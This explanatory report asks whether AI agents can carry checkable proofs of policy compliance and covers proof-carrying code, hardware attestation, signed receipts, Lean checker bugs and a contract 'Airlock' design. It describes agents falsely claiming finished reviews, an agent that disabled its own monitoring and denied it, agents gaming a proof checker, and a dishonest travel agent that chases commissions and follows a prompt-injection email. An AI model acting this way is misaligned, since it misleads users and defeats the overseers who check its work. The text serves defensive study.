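# Can autonomous agents carry checkable proofs that their actions complied with policy?

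## What would have to be proved, and to whom

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act through tools, for example to send a payment, edit a file or run a command. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, reports that agents run transactions and workflows across company boundaries, mostly without a person watching continuously. An agent's policy is the set of rules its actions must follow. It may be written in ordinary language in the agent's instructions, or in a formal language that a program can evaluate. Proof of compliance is evidence that the agent's actions followed its policy, which someone who was not watching can check.

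The relying party is whoever must decide whether to believe the evidence, such as a customer, an auditor or the business on the other side of a deal. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and controls the machine it runs on. Sometimes the relying party is also the operator. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a person who delegates to their own assistant and worries only that it will make mistakes or obey instructions that an attacker has planted in an email (prompt injection). The paper contrasts this with a client who hires an agent that another company runs. That agent may favour its provider's products when it shops for the client, and the client may have no way to inspect how it chooses. Hired agents pose the harder problem because an operator with something to hide can alter the software, the logs and any message the agent sends.

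### An overnight payment

Suppose a small company hires a bookkeeping service whose agent pays the company's invoices overnight. The policy has two clauses. The agent may spend at most 2,000 euros in total, and it may pay only payees on a list that the company has approved. By three in the morning it has spent 600 euros, and it then pays 900 euros to a supplier. (The budget and the 900 euros come from a travel-booking contract that Ciliberto and colleagues use as their running example.) When the owner of the company wakes up and wants to know whether the payment was in order, that could mean any of four questions:

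- Which software ran? The service promised a particular agent with a particular spending check in front of it, and could have run something else.
- What did it do? The agent may have paid 900 euros, or 9,000, or made a second payment that appears nowhere in its summary.
- Did that satisfy the written policy?
- Was it the right thing to do?

A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. An agent may run exactly the software that was promised and still misread an invoice. More generally, Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so even a sound check of an agent's identity does not establish what it will do next. An action can also comply with the written policy and still be wrong. If the supplier sent the same invoice twice by mistake, the second payment stays within the budget and goes to an approved payee, but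 the company has paid 900 euros it did not owe.

The question about the written policy is the one that mathematics can settle, at least for rules as simple as these. Let *s* be the amount already spent, *a* the amount of the new payment and *p* the payee. If the agent has kept to the policy so far, the new payment preserves it exactly when

*s* + *a* ≤ 2,000 and *p* is on the approved list.

With *s* = 600 and *a* = 900, the total is 1,500 euros and the policy allows the payment. If the agent had already spent 1,300 euros, the same payment to the same supplier would have broken the policy. The owner therefore can't confirm that the 900-euro payment complied from a perfect record of it alone, and also needs equally good evidence about every payment before it.

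### Why the agent's own account is not evidence

The owner could ask the agent, which will usually produce a fluent summary of the night's work. Researchers have compared such summaries with what the agents did, mostly for coding agents, whose session logs record each command.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and checked each final response against the log of what the agent had opened. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it reached the agent. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs the response misled the reader, more often by claiming a complete review than by not mentioning the gap. Nobody had pressed the agents to conceal anything. The false claims also hid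 real failures, since agents that made such claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

Agents' reports seem more reliable in ordinary use, but still not good. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and announced that the tables would now exist. The new code discarded every instruction it received because each one began with a comment, so it created no tables, and the user met the same errors after a restart. A payment agent would make the same kind of mistake if it reported an invoice as settled because it had sent the payment order, when the bank had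 refused it.

A report can also be accurate but leave out most of what the agent did. Across the 5,115 sessions studied in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), agents' reports referred on average to 9.4% of the actions the agents had executed. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. The policy in the example covers every payment made that night, and a summary that lists only the approved payments reads the same whether or not there were others. The owner needs a claim that something did not happen ("I paid nobody else"), but only 5.3% of the claims in the studied reports were of that type.

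An agent with four payments to report has less to leave out than one with 59 actions, so these rates may not carry over to bookkeeping. To the owner, a true summary and a false one look alike. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposal for messages between agents, lists several ways a false one can arise: hostile text may have steered the agent, the model may have reported a failed tool call as a success, or another process may be sending messages in the agent's name. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had removed a monitoring tool during a routine coding task and then told the user it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

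Self-reports are still useful as a list of things to check. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the session's records, and its results agreed closely with their own human annotations. The method works because the records exist separately from the report, so an owner who uses it has to ask who kept them.

### The tools

Better evidence draws on a small stock of techniques, most of them decades old.

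A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. If the owner holds the hash of the payment order and someone later changes 900 to 9,000 in the file, the file's new hash won't match the owner's. A measurement is a hash of the software or data loaded on a machine, and the owner can compare it with the hash of the program that the service promised to run. A match shows that the two programs are the same, byte for byte, but not that the program is any good. To make this comparison, the owner, or someone the owner trusts, must have computed the expected hash beforehand.

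The holder of a private key computes a digital signature from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed that exact message. The message may still be false. Ghosh points out that an agent that lies and holds its own key signs its own lie. It therefore matters who holds the key and what that party could observe. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, likens a record signed by the operator's own software to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. The crew may be honest and careful, but "the witness is also the suspect". Sokolov's alternative is the flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

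A genuine signed report can also be out of date. The bookkeeping service could run the promised software on Monday, keep the signed report, and present it again on Friday after switching to cheaper software. To prevent this, the relying party sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and accepts only a report that includes that number in its signed contents. Monday's report would fail this check because it was signed before Friday's nonce was sent. An owner who is asleep when the payment is made needs a program to send the nonce, or has to settle for other evidence that the report is recent, such as a timestamp from a clock that both sides trust.

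A formal proof is an argument written in a logical language so that a program can check every step. The proof obligation is the exact statement the proof must establish before an action or program is accepted. For the 900-euro payment, the obligation could be that, given that 600 euros have already gone out, the total stays at or below 2,000 euros and the payee is on the list, whatever the bank answers. The proof considers the bank's possible answers case by case.

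1. If the bank accepts the order, the total becomes 600 + 900 = 1,500 euros, which is within the limit.
2. If the bank refuses, the total stays at 600 euros.
3. The list contains the supplier's name, whatever the bank does.

The argument is complete because the formal description of the payment tool allows no other answer from the bank. If 1,300 euros had already been spent, acceptance would bring the total to 2,200 euros, making the obligation false, and a sound checker would reject every attempt to prove it. Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is mechanical, so the untrusted agent can search for the proof and a small program that people can inspect can check it. Proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a formal proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy, introduced this division of labour in the 1990s.

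A proof for one payment protects the company only if no money can leave without one. Security engineers call a component that every action must pass through, and that can refuse it, a reference monitor. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the idea in its glossary entry *general reference monitor concept* as an abstract model of the properties that any mechanism for enforcing a constraint needs. Traditionally there are three: the mechanism runs on every access, an attacker cannot tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to analyse. The first is called complete mediation, and for an agent it means that no action can reach the world without passing the reference monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. In the example, a payment gateway that holds the only credentials for the company's bank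 account achieves complete mediation, as long as the account is the only way to spend the company's money. If somebody has saved the company's card number in a browser that the agent can open, the agent can exceed the budget even if the gateway checks every payment it sees.

The trusted base of a piece of evidence is everything that must work correctly for the evidence to hold. For the formal proof above, it includes the proof checker, the gateway, the figure of 600 euros, the approved list and the description of how the bank behaves. If the bank charges a fee that the description leaves out, the proof remains valid but the total is wrong. The advantage is that the agent does not have to be trusted. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that a relying party can examine such a base once and reuse the result for any agent that works behind the same gateway.

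### Three things sold as proof

Several recent systems for agents have "proof" in their names, but the word refers to quite different things. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, it means a mathematical proof. The agent must supply a checkable derivation with each tool call, and the call runs only if the checker accepts it. If the trusted base is sound, the proof would show the company's owner that the 900-euro payment complied with both clauses, but not whether the supplier had sent the invoice twice.

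In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use "proof" to mean a report signed by hardware. A guardrail is a program or model that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them. Jin and colleagues run the agent and its guardrail inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area designed to keep out even the machine's administrator. Other designs rely on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores measurements and signs reports of them. The signed report from the TEE contains the measurement of the guardrail program and a hash of the agent's input and response. A user who checks it can conclude that this guardrail was in place when the agent produced this response. The report doesn't show whether the guardrail judged correctly, and the operator might have found a way to fool it. Jin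 and colleagues warn against advertising the result as proof of safety.

The third object is a signed log entry, also called an action record or receipt. Ghosh, who uses PCM for "Proof-Carrying Messages", says the proof "is not a formal derivation" but cryptographic evidence that some party other than the agent recorded an event. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, uses "proof" similarly, for a certificate that sets out which action was authorised, under whose authority, with what approval and with what evidence afterwards. A good receipt could show the owner that a 900-euro payment to the supplier went through at three in the morning on the company's authority. Ghosh's claims establish only that something happened, so the receipt would remain valid even if the bank reversed the transfer an hour later. The signer is also part of the trusted base. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points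 out that in Agent Receipts, an open specification for such records, the agent platform signs them. The key is therefore on the operator's side, and the owner still has to trust the bookkeeping service.

Most directly, the derivation addresses whether the payment satisfied the policy, the hardware report addresses which software ran, and the log entry addresses what the agent did. None of them addresses whether paying was right.

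This is partly why the field has not settled on one method. Some researchers want a formal proof attached to every action before it runs. Others would rather certify the machine and the software, or have someone independent sign a record of each action. Still others want to check the agent's behaviour itself, since a known program can still behave badly. They disagree about whether anyone can write the policy as a rule that a program can check, whether a relying party can believe the hardware's signature when the operator possesses the machine, and whether the evidence covers every action and matches what happened in the world.

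## Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety. The aim was to let applications install their own code in an operating system's kernel, the part that controls the whole machine. Some tasks run much faster with a small piece of the application's code in the kernel, but that code can overwrite anything in memory, and there is no reason to trust whoever wrote it.

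There were already several defences. The kernel could interpret the code and check each memory access as it happened, but this was slow. A tool could insert these checks into the code, or the kernel could accept only programs written in a safe language and compiled by a trusted compiler. A trusted compiler could also sign its output, and a signature is quick to check. Necula and Lee objected that a signature shows only where a program came from, not whether it is safe. A year later, Necula added in *Proof-Carrying Code* that even trusted people make errors or act maliciously, and that the compilers they write can be faulty or malicious too.

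In proof-carrying code, the producer of a program does the harder work of proving that it complies with a policy, and the recipient checks the proof. Necula calls these steps certification and validation. Certification can be slow and can need help from a person, but the producer does it once, in advance, however many times the code later runs.

### How it works

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It contains rules for turning a program into a logical formula, the axioms that a proof may use, and a precondition, which states what the recipient guarantees when it starts the program (for example, where in memory the input lies).
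2. The producer runs a verification-condition generator on the program. This tool works backwards from the last instruction and adds a condition for every instruction that touches memory, such as "this address is readable". The resulting formula is the proof obligation: whenever the precondition holds, all of these conditions hold too.
3. The producer finds a proof of the formula, by any method, and attaches it to the machine code.
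4. The recipient runs the generator again on the code it received, and a small checker tests whether the attached proof really proves that formula.
5. If it does, the processor runs the code directly, with no further checks.

The method needs no cryptography. The recipient computes the formula itself, so it does not have to rely on the producer's claim about what was proved. Altering the code in transit usually changes the formula, so the old proof no longer matches it. If the altered code still has a valid proof, it is also safe.

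To connect the formula with what the machine does, Necula and Lee defined an idealised processor that halts before any forbidden memory access. They proved that a program with a valid proof never halts in this way. The real processor lacks this safeguard, but such a program behaves the same on both because it never triggers the safeguard.

### A packet filter

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters. A packet filter is a short routine that looks at each packet arriving from the network and decides whether an application wants it. In words, their safety policy lets a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. All jumps must go forward, so every filter finishes, and the filter must leave certain registers alone. (Registers are the processor's own small storage slots.)

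When the kernel calls a filter, register *r1* holds the address of the packet and *r2* its length in bytes. The part of the precondition that covers reading the packet is:

- *r2* ≥ 64, because 64 bytes is the minimum length of an Ethernet packet;
- for every *i* that is divisible by 8 and satisfies 0 ≤ *i* < *r2*, the eight-byte word at address *r1* + *i* is readable.

Consider a filter that accepts only IP packets, the ordinary traffic of the internet. It needs the packet's type, which is in bytes 12 and 13. The processor loads eight bytes at a time, so the filter loads the word at *r1* + 8, picks out the two bytes and compares them with the code for IP. Only the load touches the packet in memory. The generator starts at the final return instruction, which adds no condition, passes back over the comparison, and reaches the load, which adds one. The obligation is therefore:

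for all register values and memory contents, if the precondition holds, then the word at *r1* + 8 is readable.

The proof substitutes 8 for *i* in the precondition. Eight is divisible by 8, at least 0, and less than *r2* because *r2* is at least 64. The word is therefore readable, whatever packet arrives.

If the filter loaded the word at *r1* + 64 instead, the proof would have to show that 64 < *r2*, which is false for a packet of exactly 64 bytes. No proof exists, so the kernel would reject the filter. The producer can fix the filter by adding an instruction that skips the load unless *r2* is greater than 64. The generator produces a condition for each path at a branch, and the condition for the path with the load now includes the assumption that *r2* > 64, so it can be proved. Necula and Lee note more generally that when a proof is hard to find, the producer can insert a run-time check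 and prove something easier.

### The 1996 results

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. They chose an unsafe language to show that the method works for heavily optimised code.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Total size (bytes) | Time to check proof (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
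| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The total size includes the proof, which was about three times as large as the code. Generating a proof took 5 to 10 seconds with a theorem prover that Necula and Lee called a toy. The prover sometimes could not continue until a programmer added a new fact about arithmetic, but it saved these facts and soon handled most practical filters without help.

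They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The standard BSD system's interpreted filters were about ten times slower than the proven filters, and filters written in the safe subset of Modula-3 took about twice as long. The proven filters ran about 25% faster than versions with inserted checks. Checking the proof takes time at the start. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for this after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with the version with inserted checks. At the network's average of about 1,000 packets a second, that is about one second and half a minute, respectively.

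Packet filters are an easy case because they are short and contain no loops. Necula and Lee also tried a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum in a loop. Checking the proof took 3.6 milliseconds, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand. An invariant is a property that is true when the loop starts and remains true after each pass. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. Proofs can also, in principle, grow exponentially with the length of the program, though none of their examples did.

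### Finding a proof and checking one

No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will break a policy such as a ban on certain memory accesses, but this does not by itself rule out proof-carrying code. Rice's theorem states a similar limit: no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem does not apply directly here, because a forbidden memory access happens during a run and need not affect the result. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) shows that the same argument still works. If a program known to break the policy is changed to first run a harmless simulation of some other computation, the combined program breaks the policy exactly if the simulated computation finishes. A procedure that could sort all programs into safe and unsafe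 could therefore tell which computations finish, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Proof-carrying code avoids the problem because the recipient only has to decide whether a particular text is a valid proof of a particular formula, rather than sort all programs into safe and unsafe. The number of steps this takes has a limit that depends on the size of the text. However, the recipient rejects some safe programs, either because the producer failed to find a proof or because the logic contains none. This kind of error is acceptable for the kernel, since rejecting a filter only reduces speed. It would probably be acceptable for the small company from the earlier example too, since a legitimate payment would only be delayed until morning if the bookkeeping agent could not prove that it complies.

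Testing cannot replace the proof, because safety must hold for every input and every length of run. Kang and Kim point out that passing tests cover only the inputs tested. They also prove that however good an AI system is at proposing proofs or attacks, a search with a fixed budget will fail to find the flaw in some unsafe programs.

Necula and Lee saw automatic proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to using proof-carrying code in practice. Better search reduces this obstacle by finding more of the proofs that exist. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, many with machine-checkable proofs. Proof obligations about budgets and payee lists are far simpler than the theorems in those manuscripts, so finding proofs is unlikely to be what limits the method's use for agents.

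### What the recipient still has to trust

In the 1996 system, the proof checker took about five pages of C code. Necula and Lee suggested that a programmer who distrusted their version could easily write another. The rest of the trusted base was larger. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) notes that the verification-condition generator in one later implementation ran to 23,000 lines of C. If the generator has a bug, the producer proves the wrong formula and the recipient checks that same formula.

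Appel dropped the generator and described the processor's instructions directly in logic. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues built such a system with a trusted base of under 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for SpecialJ, an earlier system for Java programs. The specification, which covers the logic, the arithmetic, the Sparc processor and the definition of "safe", took up 1,865 of their lines. They stressed that an accurate checker is useless if it checks the wrong theorem. The smaller base also requires the producer to prove much more. In a later textbook chapter, Necula kept the generator for this reason, and reported that his design had scaled to very large programs.

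The formula for the packet-filter policy allows reads that the policy's wording forbids. The wording lets a filter read only the packet and the scratch area, but the formula makes an eight-byte word readable if its first byte lies inside the packet. With a packet of 65 bytes, a filter may therefore load bytes 64 to 71, although only byte 64 is in the packet. This is probably harmless if the kernel stores packets in whole words, but a proof checker would not detect the difference.

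Kang and Kim list four things that a safety proof depends on but cannot establish. The checker must accept only valid proofs, the logic must be free of contradictions, the formal policy must mean what people intended, and the model of the system must match the system in use. Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. However, mathematicians have studied the standard theories for about a century, and every proof in a theory relies on the same assumption that the theory is consistent.

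The first condition has failed several times in 2026 in Lean, a programming language and one of the most widely used proof checkers. A core program, called the kernel, checks every step of a Lean proof. The worst failure for a kernel is to accept a proof of False, a statement that is false by definition, because any statement can be proved from it.

- On 22 July Lean (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, malicious code had to run in the same process as the kernel. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, was not affected.
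- On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. The proof was invalid and exploited another kernel bug. The developers fixed it an hour after receiving a report, according to their account as quoted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. This bug did get past comparator, as Lean acknowledged. An independent checker called nanoda did not share it, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit this bug and a separate one in nanoda at the same time.
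- On 14 September Lean closed three more routes to a proof of False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. Nanoda had accepted one of the bogus proofs as well.

Other flaws lay outside the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes using a fault in a function that cuts up strings to get Lean to accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns about the native_decide command, which makes a proof depend on Lean's entire compiler as well as the kernel. Compiler bugs have led to proofs of False.

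The three bugs fixed in September need deliberately constructed input, so someone checking their own honest work is unlikely to encounter them. The risk is greater for a relying party who receives proofs from an operator with something to hide, and Lean's developers say that these bugs matter for proofs from untrusted sources. AI increases that risk, because the models that make proofs easier to find have also been good at finding flaws in checkers.

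One reasonable defence is to require two independent checkers to agree, although the nanoda cases show that this can fail. Another is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) does this for parts of a Lean checker written in Lean, and the work uncovered a soundness bug. The simplest defence for an agent's payments may be a smaller checker. Several of the Lean bugs came from features that make Lean fast or expressive, such as stored answers to earlier queries and elaborate data types, and a proof that 600 + 900 ≤ 2,000 needs none of these.

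### From programs to requests

An AI agent is also a program, so one might try to attach a proof to the agent itself. Most of its behaviour comes from a neural network, a large collection of numbers set by training. A proof might show that the software running the network reads only its own memory. That would be useful to the machine's owner, but the proof would hold equally well for a network that pays forged invoices. To prove more, the company would need a formula that defines good conduct for every possible input, and no such formula exists. Whether an invoice is genuine depends on facts about the supplier that appear nowhere in the program. Kang and Kim similarly distinguish the validity of a proof, which depends on mathematics alone, from the correctness of something learned from data, which depends on the world, so no checker can settle it in the same way.

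Later work therefore attaches the proof to the action the agent requests. *Proof-carrying authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) took the first step, long before AI agents. A server normally works out for itself whether its rules allow a request, such as one to open a file. Appel and Felten wanted rules general enough to express several existing systems for authenticating users, including the X.509 certificates that secure websites use. They chose a logic so expressive that no procedure can decide every question in it. They solved this problem as Necula and Lee had, by requiring a proof. The user submits one with each request, and the server only has to check it.

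In the bookkeeping example, the bank could receive a request to pay the supplier, signed with the agent's key. The request would come with a statement signed by the company that the bookkeeping service may authorise payments to listed payees, and a statement signed by the service that the holder of this key may act for it. The proof uses these statements and the company's list of payees to show that the company has authorised the payment. The bank checks the signatures and each step of the proof, and does not need to know how the service organises its agents.

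*A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, by Bauer, Schneider and Felten, applies the idea in a working system that controls access to web pages. The statements that make up a policy can be stored on different computers, and the system finds the ones a proof needs. It can also hide parts of the policy from users who have no right to see them.

A proof about a request gives a narrower guarantee than a proof about a program. The packet filter's proof covers every packet, while the bank needs a new proof for each payment. The bank's proof also relies on cryptography because its premises are signed statements, so a thief who steals the agent's key can build a valid proof. It covers only the payee list, not the budget. Proof-Carrying Contracts include the budget in the proof for each tool call.

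## Attaching a formal proof to every tool call

Proof-Carrying Contracts, which Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026, make an agent prove that each tool call keeps to an agreed contract, whatever the tool does in response. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before making the call. This is the strongest current case that agents can carry proofs of compliance, because the guarantee holds even if an attacker has hijacked the agent or an operator built it to cheat. So far the case is mathematical, with no measurements of agents at work.

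The method divides the work as proof-carrying code does, but an agent under a contract proves one action at a time. It can look at the result of each action before choosing the next, and it never has to prove anything about its plan or reasoning.

### The travel contract

In the example that Ciliberto and colleagues use throughout, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency built its agent and runs it for its own business, and the family cannot inspect it. The contract has three main clauses, which must hold at every instant while it runs:

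- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- It discloses the passport only to the consulate.
- It books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, given by an AI model and prompt that both sides fixed when they signed.

The contract also has a goal, which is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. The Airlock holds the passport and, in escrow, the agency's payment of 300 euros, which is separate from the travel budget. If the agent proves it has reached the goal, the Airlock releases the payment to the agency. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock returns the money to the family.

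To make this checkable, the parties write the clauses as a formula about the contract's records. Let *x* stand for the records at some moment. The clauses hold when

- *x*.spent ≤ 2,000,
- *x*.disclosed ⊆ {consulate}, meaning that the list of people who have received the passport contains nobody except the consulate, and
- *x*.rating(*h*) ≥ 7 for every booking (*h*, *n*, *m*) in *x*.booked, where *h* is the hotel, *n* the night and *m* the most that the hotel may charge.

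The amount spent includes money that has been committed but not yet charged. A booking capped at 900 euros uses up 900 euros of the budget as soon as the Airlock records it, even if the hotel charges the card a week later.

The contract also needs a model of what may happen while each tool runs. The model of the booking tool could allow two outcomes. Either the records stay as they were, or they gain the new booking and the amount spent rises by *m*. A model may include outcomes that never occur in practice, but it must not omit any that can. It covers the states during a call as well as the final state, because a clause that must hold at every instant could fail halfway through a payment. It also covers changes other people cause during the call, such as a new email or a hotel's cancellation.

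Finally, the contract defines a view, the part of the records the agent may see. The travel agent sees all the task records and the emails it has retrieved, but not the contents of the passport. It can ask the Airlock to send the passport without holding a copy.

### What each call must prove

From the clauses, the models and the view, the Airlock works out the proof obligation for each call. Suppose the agent calls a tool with input *i*, having seen the view *v*. The obligation is:

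∀*s* [ *s* is active, View(*s*) = *v* and *C*(*s*) ] ⇒ [ ∃*s′* *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) ] and [ ∀*s′* ( *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) ⇒ *C*(*s′*) ) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *s* is a state in which the call might start. A state is active if the contract has started and not yet ended.
- View(*s*) is what the agent would see in state *s*.
- *C*(*s*) means that the clauses hold in *s*.
- *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) means that, according to the tool's model, a call with input *i* that starts in *s* may pass through or end in the state *s′*.
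- ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", and ⇒ means "implies".

The agent considers every state that fits what it has seen and satisfies the clauses. For each one, it must prove that the model covers this call and that every state the call may lead to also satisfies the clauses.

Without the first part, a call that the model does not cover would pass automatically, since a claim about every possible outcome is true when the model lists no outcomes. The first part also lets a contract restrict a tool. The model for the tool that releases the escrow lists no outcomes unless the agent has reached the goal, so any proof that permits payment must show that the agent has reached it.

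The view matters because the agent has to allow for whatever it can't see. If the contract hid the amount already spent, the agent couldn't rule out having already committed exactly 2,000 euros, so it couldn't prove that any booking with a price above zero complied with the policy. Hiding the passport's contents doesn't limit what the agent can prove, because no clause depends on them.

The Airlock writes the obligation itself, as the recipient of proof-carrying code does, so that the agent cannot substitute an easier statement. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a macro, a rule for rewriting source text, that replaces the obligation with "True", which would make the resulting proof valid but worthless. They cite a case in which agents used notation this way to exploit a Lean submission system. The Airlock can avoid the problem by building the obligation directly in the language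 of Lean's kernel, where the agent's notation has no effect.

### Time and the Airlock

A proof takes time to find, and the records may change in the meantime. So the agent states how long its proof should remain usable, and proves that the call would be safe at any point in that period. The Airlock measures the period by counting its routine checks of the contract rather than seconds. A longer period gives the agent more time to search, but it can make the obligation harder to prove, because more may have changed by the time the call runs.

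The Airlock also rejects any proof that relies on a view from before the most recent tool call. Otherwise the agent could look at an empty ledger, prove separately that each of two 1,200-euro bookings fits the budget, and submit both. Each proof would be correct for the ledger the agent saw, but the total would be 2,400 euros.

Some contracts can fail while the agent does nothing. The Airlock has a control routine for this, which it runs between the agent's calls. The routine can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that runs computing jobs in the cloud, where the bill grows until somebody stops the jobs. Their clause is

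*b* + *r* × *h* ≤ *B*,

where *b* is the bill so far, *r* the highest rate at which it can grow, *h* the time still needed to shut the jobs down, and *B* the budget. Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the jobs cost at most 12 euros an hour, and a shutdown takes up to 15 minutes. The contract must then always keep 3 euros in reserve. If the control routine checks every five minutes, in which the bill can grow by 1 euro, it can safely wait while the bill is at most 96 euros. Above that it stops the jobs, and the final bill stays within 100 euros. The agent cannot spend the reserve, because it could not prove that a call which did so kept the clause true.

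The control routine also starts the contract, but only when the clauses hold and everything is in place, such as the escrow. Otherwise, the contract never begins and the agent can make no calls.

### A session with a dishonest agent

Ciliberto and colleagues describe a session in which the travel agency's agent works partly for itself. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The price is well within the budget, but the hotel has no rating yet, so the obligation is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, hoping for a higher rating, the Airlock returns the recorded 5.

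The agent then asks to book the first night at the Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, for up to 900 euros. Leaving aside the 30-day deadline, the proof is as follows.

1. The booking tool's model covers this call, so at least one outcome exists.
2. If the records stay as they were, the clauses hold because they held before the call.
3. If the records gain the booking, the amount spent rises from 0 to 900 euros, which is at most 2,000. The list of people who have received the passport does not change. The only booked hotel has a rating of 8, which is at least 7.

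The model allows no other outcomes, so the proof is complete. The Airlock accepts it and makes the booking.

Next, the agent downloads its email. One message is a prompt injection, in which an attacker posing as the visa office asks the agent to send the passport to x@visa.io. The agent tries to do so. But the model of the sending tool includes a state in which x@visa.io has received the passport, and the second clause is false in that state. No valid proof exists, so the Airlock sends nothing, without needing to recognise the message as an attack. The agent cannot send the passport by another route either, because it never holds a copy and every tool that can send the passport records the recipient.

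The agent later tries to collect its payment while the visa is still pending. The Airlock rejects the request because the agent cannot prove the goal. The same request succeeds once the agent has booked the other two nights, sent the passport to the consulate and received the visa. The Airlock then releases the 300 euros without asking the family, so the family cannot withhold payment for finished work.

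The agent can still act selfishly in ways the contract doesn't forbid. If two hotels both have a rating of 8, it can choose the one that pays a commission, even if the other would suit the family better.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem covers every possible sequence of requests and proofs that an agent might send. From the moment the contract starts until it closes, the clauses hold at every instant, including in the middle of a call. It rests on four assumptions:

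- The proof checker accepts only true statements.
- The models cover everything the tools can do.
- The control routine starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and keeps them true whenever it runs.
- The Airlock runs as designed. In particular, the call it makes is exactly the one whose proof it checked.

The contract starts in a state where the clauses hold. If the next step is a control step, they still hold by the third assumption. If it is a tool call, the Airlock has accepted a proof that they hold in every state the model allows, and the model covers every state the real tool can reach. The following step therefore also starts from a compliant state, and the same argument applies to it.

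This argument does not depend on the agent's intentions. A malicious agent can choose which calls to request and which proofs to submit, but it cannot make a false obligation provable. It could still break the contract by acting outside the Airlock, for example by erasing a ledger entry or using a payment password directly. Including such actions in the tools' models would not help, because every call would then risk a breach and the agent could not prove any of them safe.

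Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the agent affects the world only through the calls it requests. Under this assumption, they prove that any effect a tool can have with a malicious agent present is one it could also have with no agent running. The models then need checking once per system rather than once per agent. To isolate the agent, they suggest running it in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or passwords. Its only network connection, if the contract allows one, would be to the company that hosts the AI model. That company would see everything the agent sends it, which under the travel contract could include the family's emails but not the passport.

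The guarantee extends from the records to the world under two further assumptions. The records must describe the world correctly (fidelity), and the clauses must be enough for the protection the parties want (adequacy). Other theorems establish that a contract like the travel contract can end in only one of three ways. It never starts, it is settled after the agent has proved the goal, or the control routine terminates it. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

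Ciliberto and colleagues published versions of their definitions and proofs that Lean can check, so the main uncertainty lies in the assumptions rather than the mathematics. The Lean bugs found in 2026 show that the first assumption, that the checker accepts only valid proofs, can fail. An agent that exploited such a bug could make any call the tools allow. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring several checkers to agree.

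None of the theorems guarantees that the agent will finish the job. An agent that finds no proofs does no harm, but it also gets nothing done. An agent can also comply with every clause and still make itself less likely to finish. If it books the first two nights for 900 and 1,000 euros, it has 100 euros left for the third and may find no hotel at that price. The Airlock would eventually return the escrow, but the family would still have commitments of up to 1,900 euros for a trip that is missing a night.

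### Compared with a permission policy

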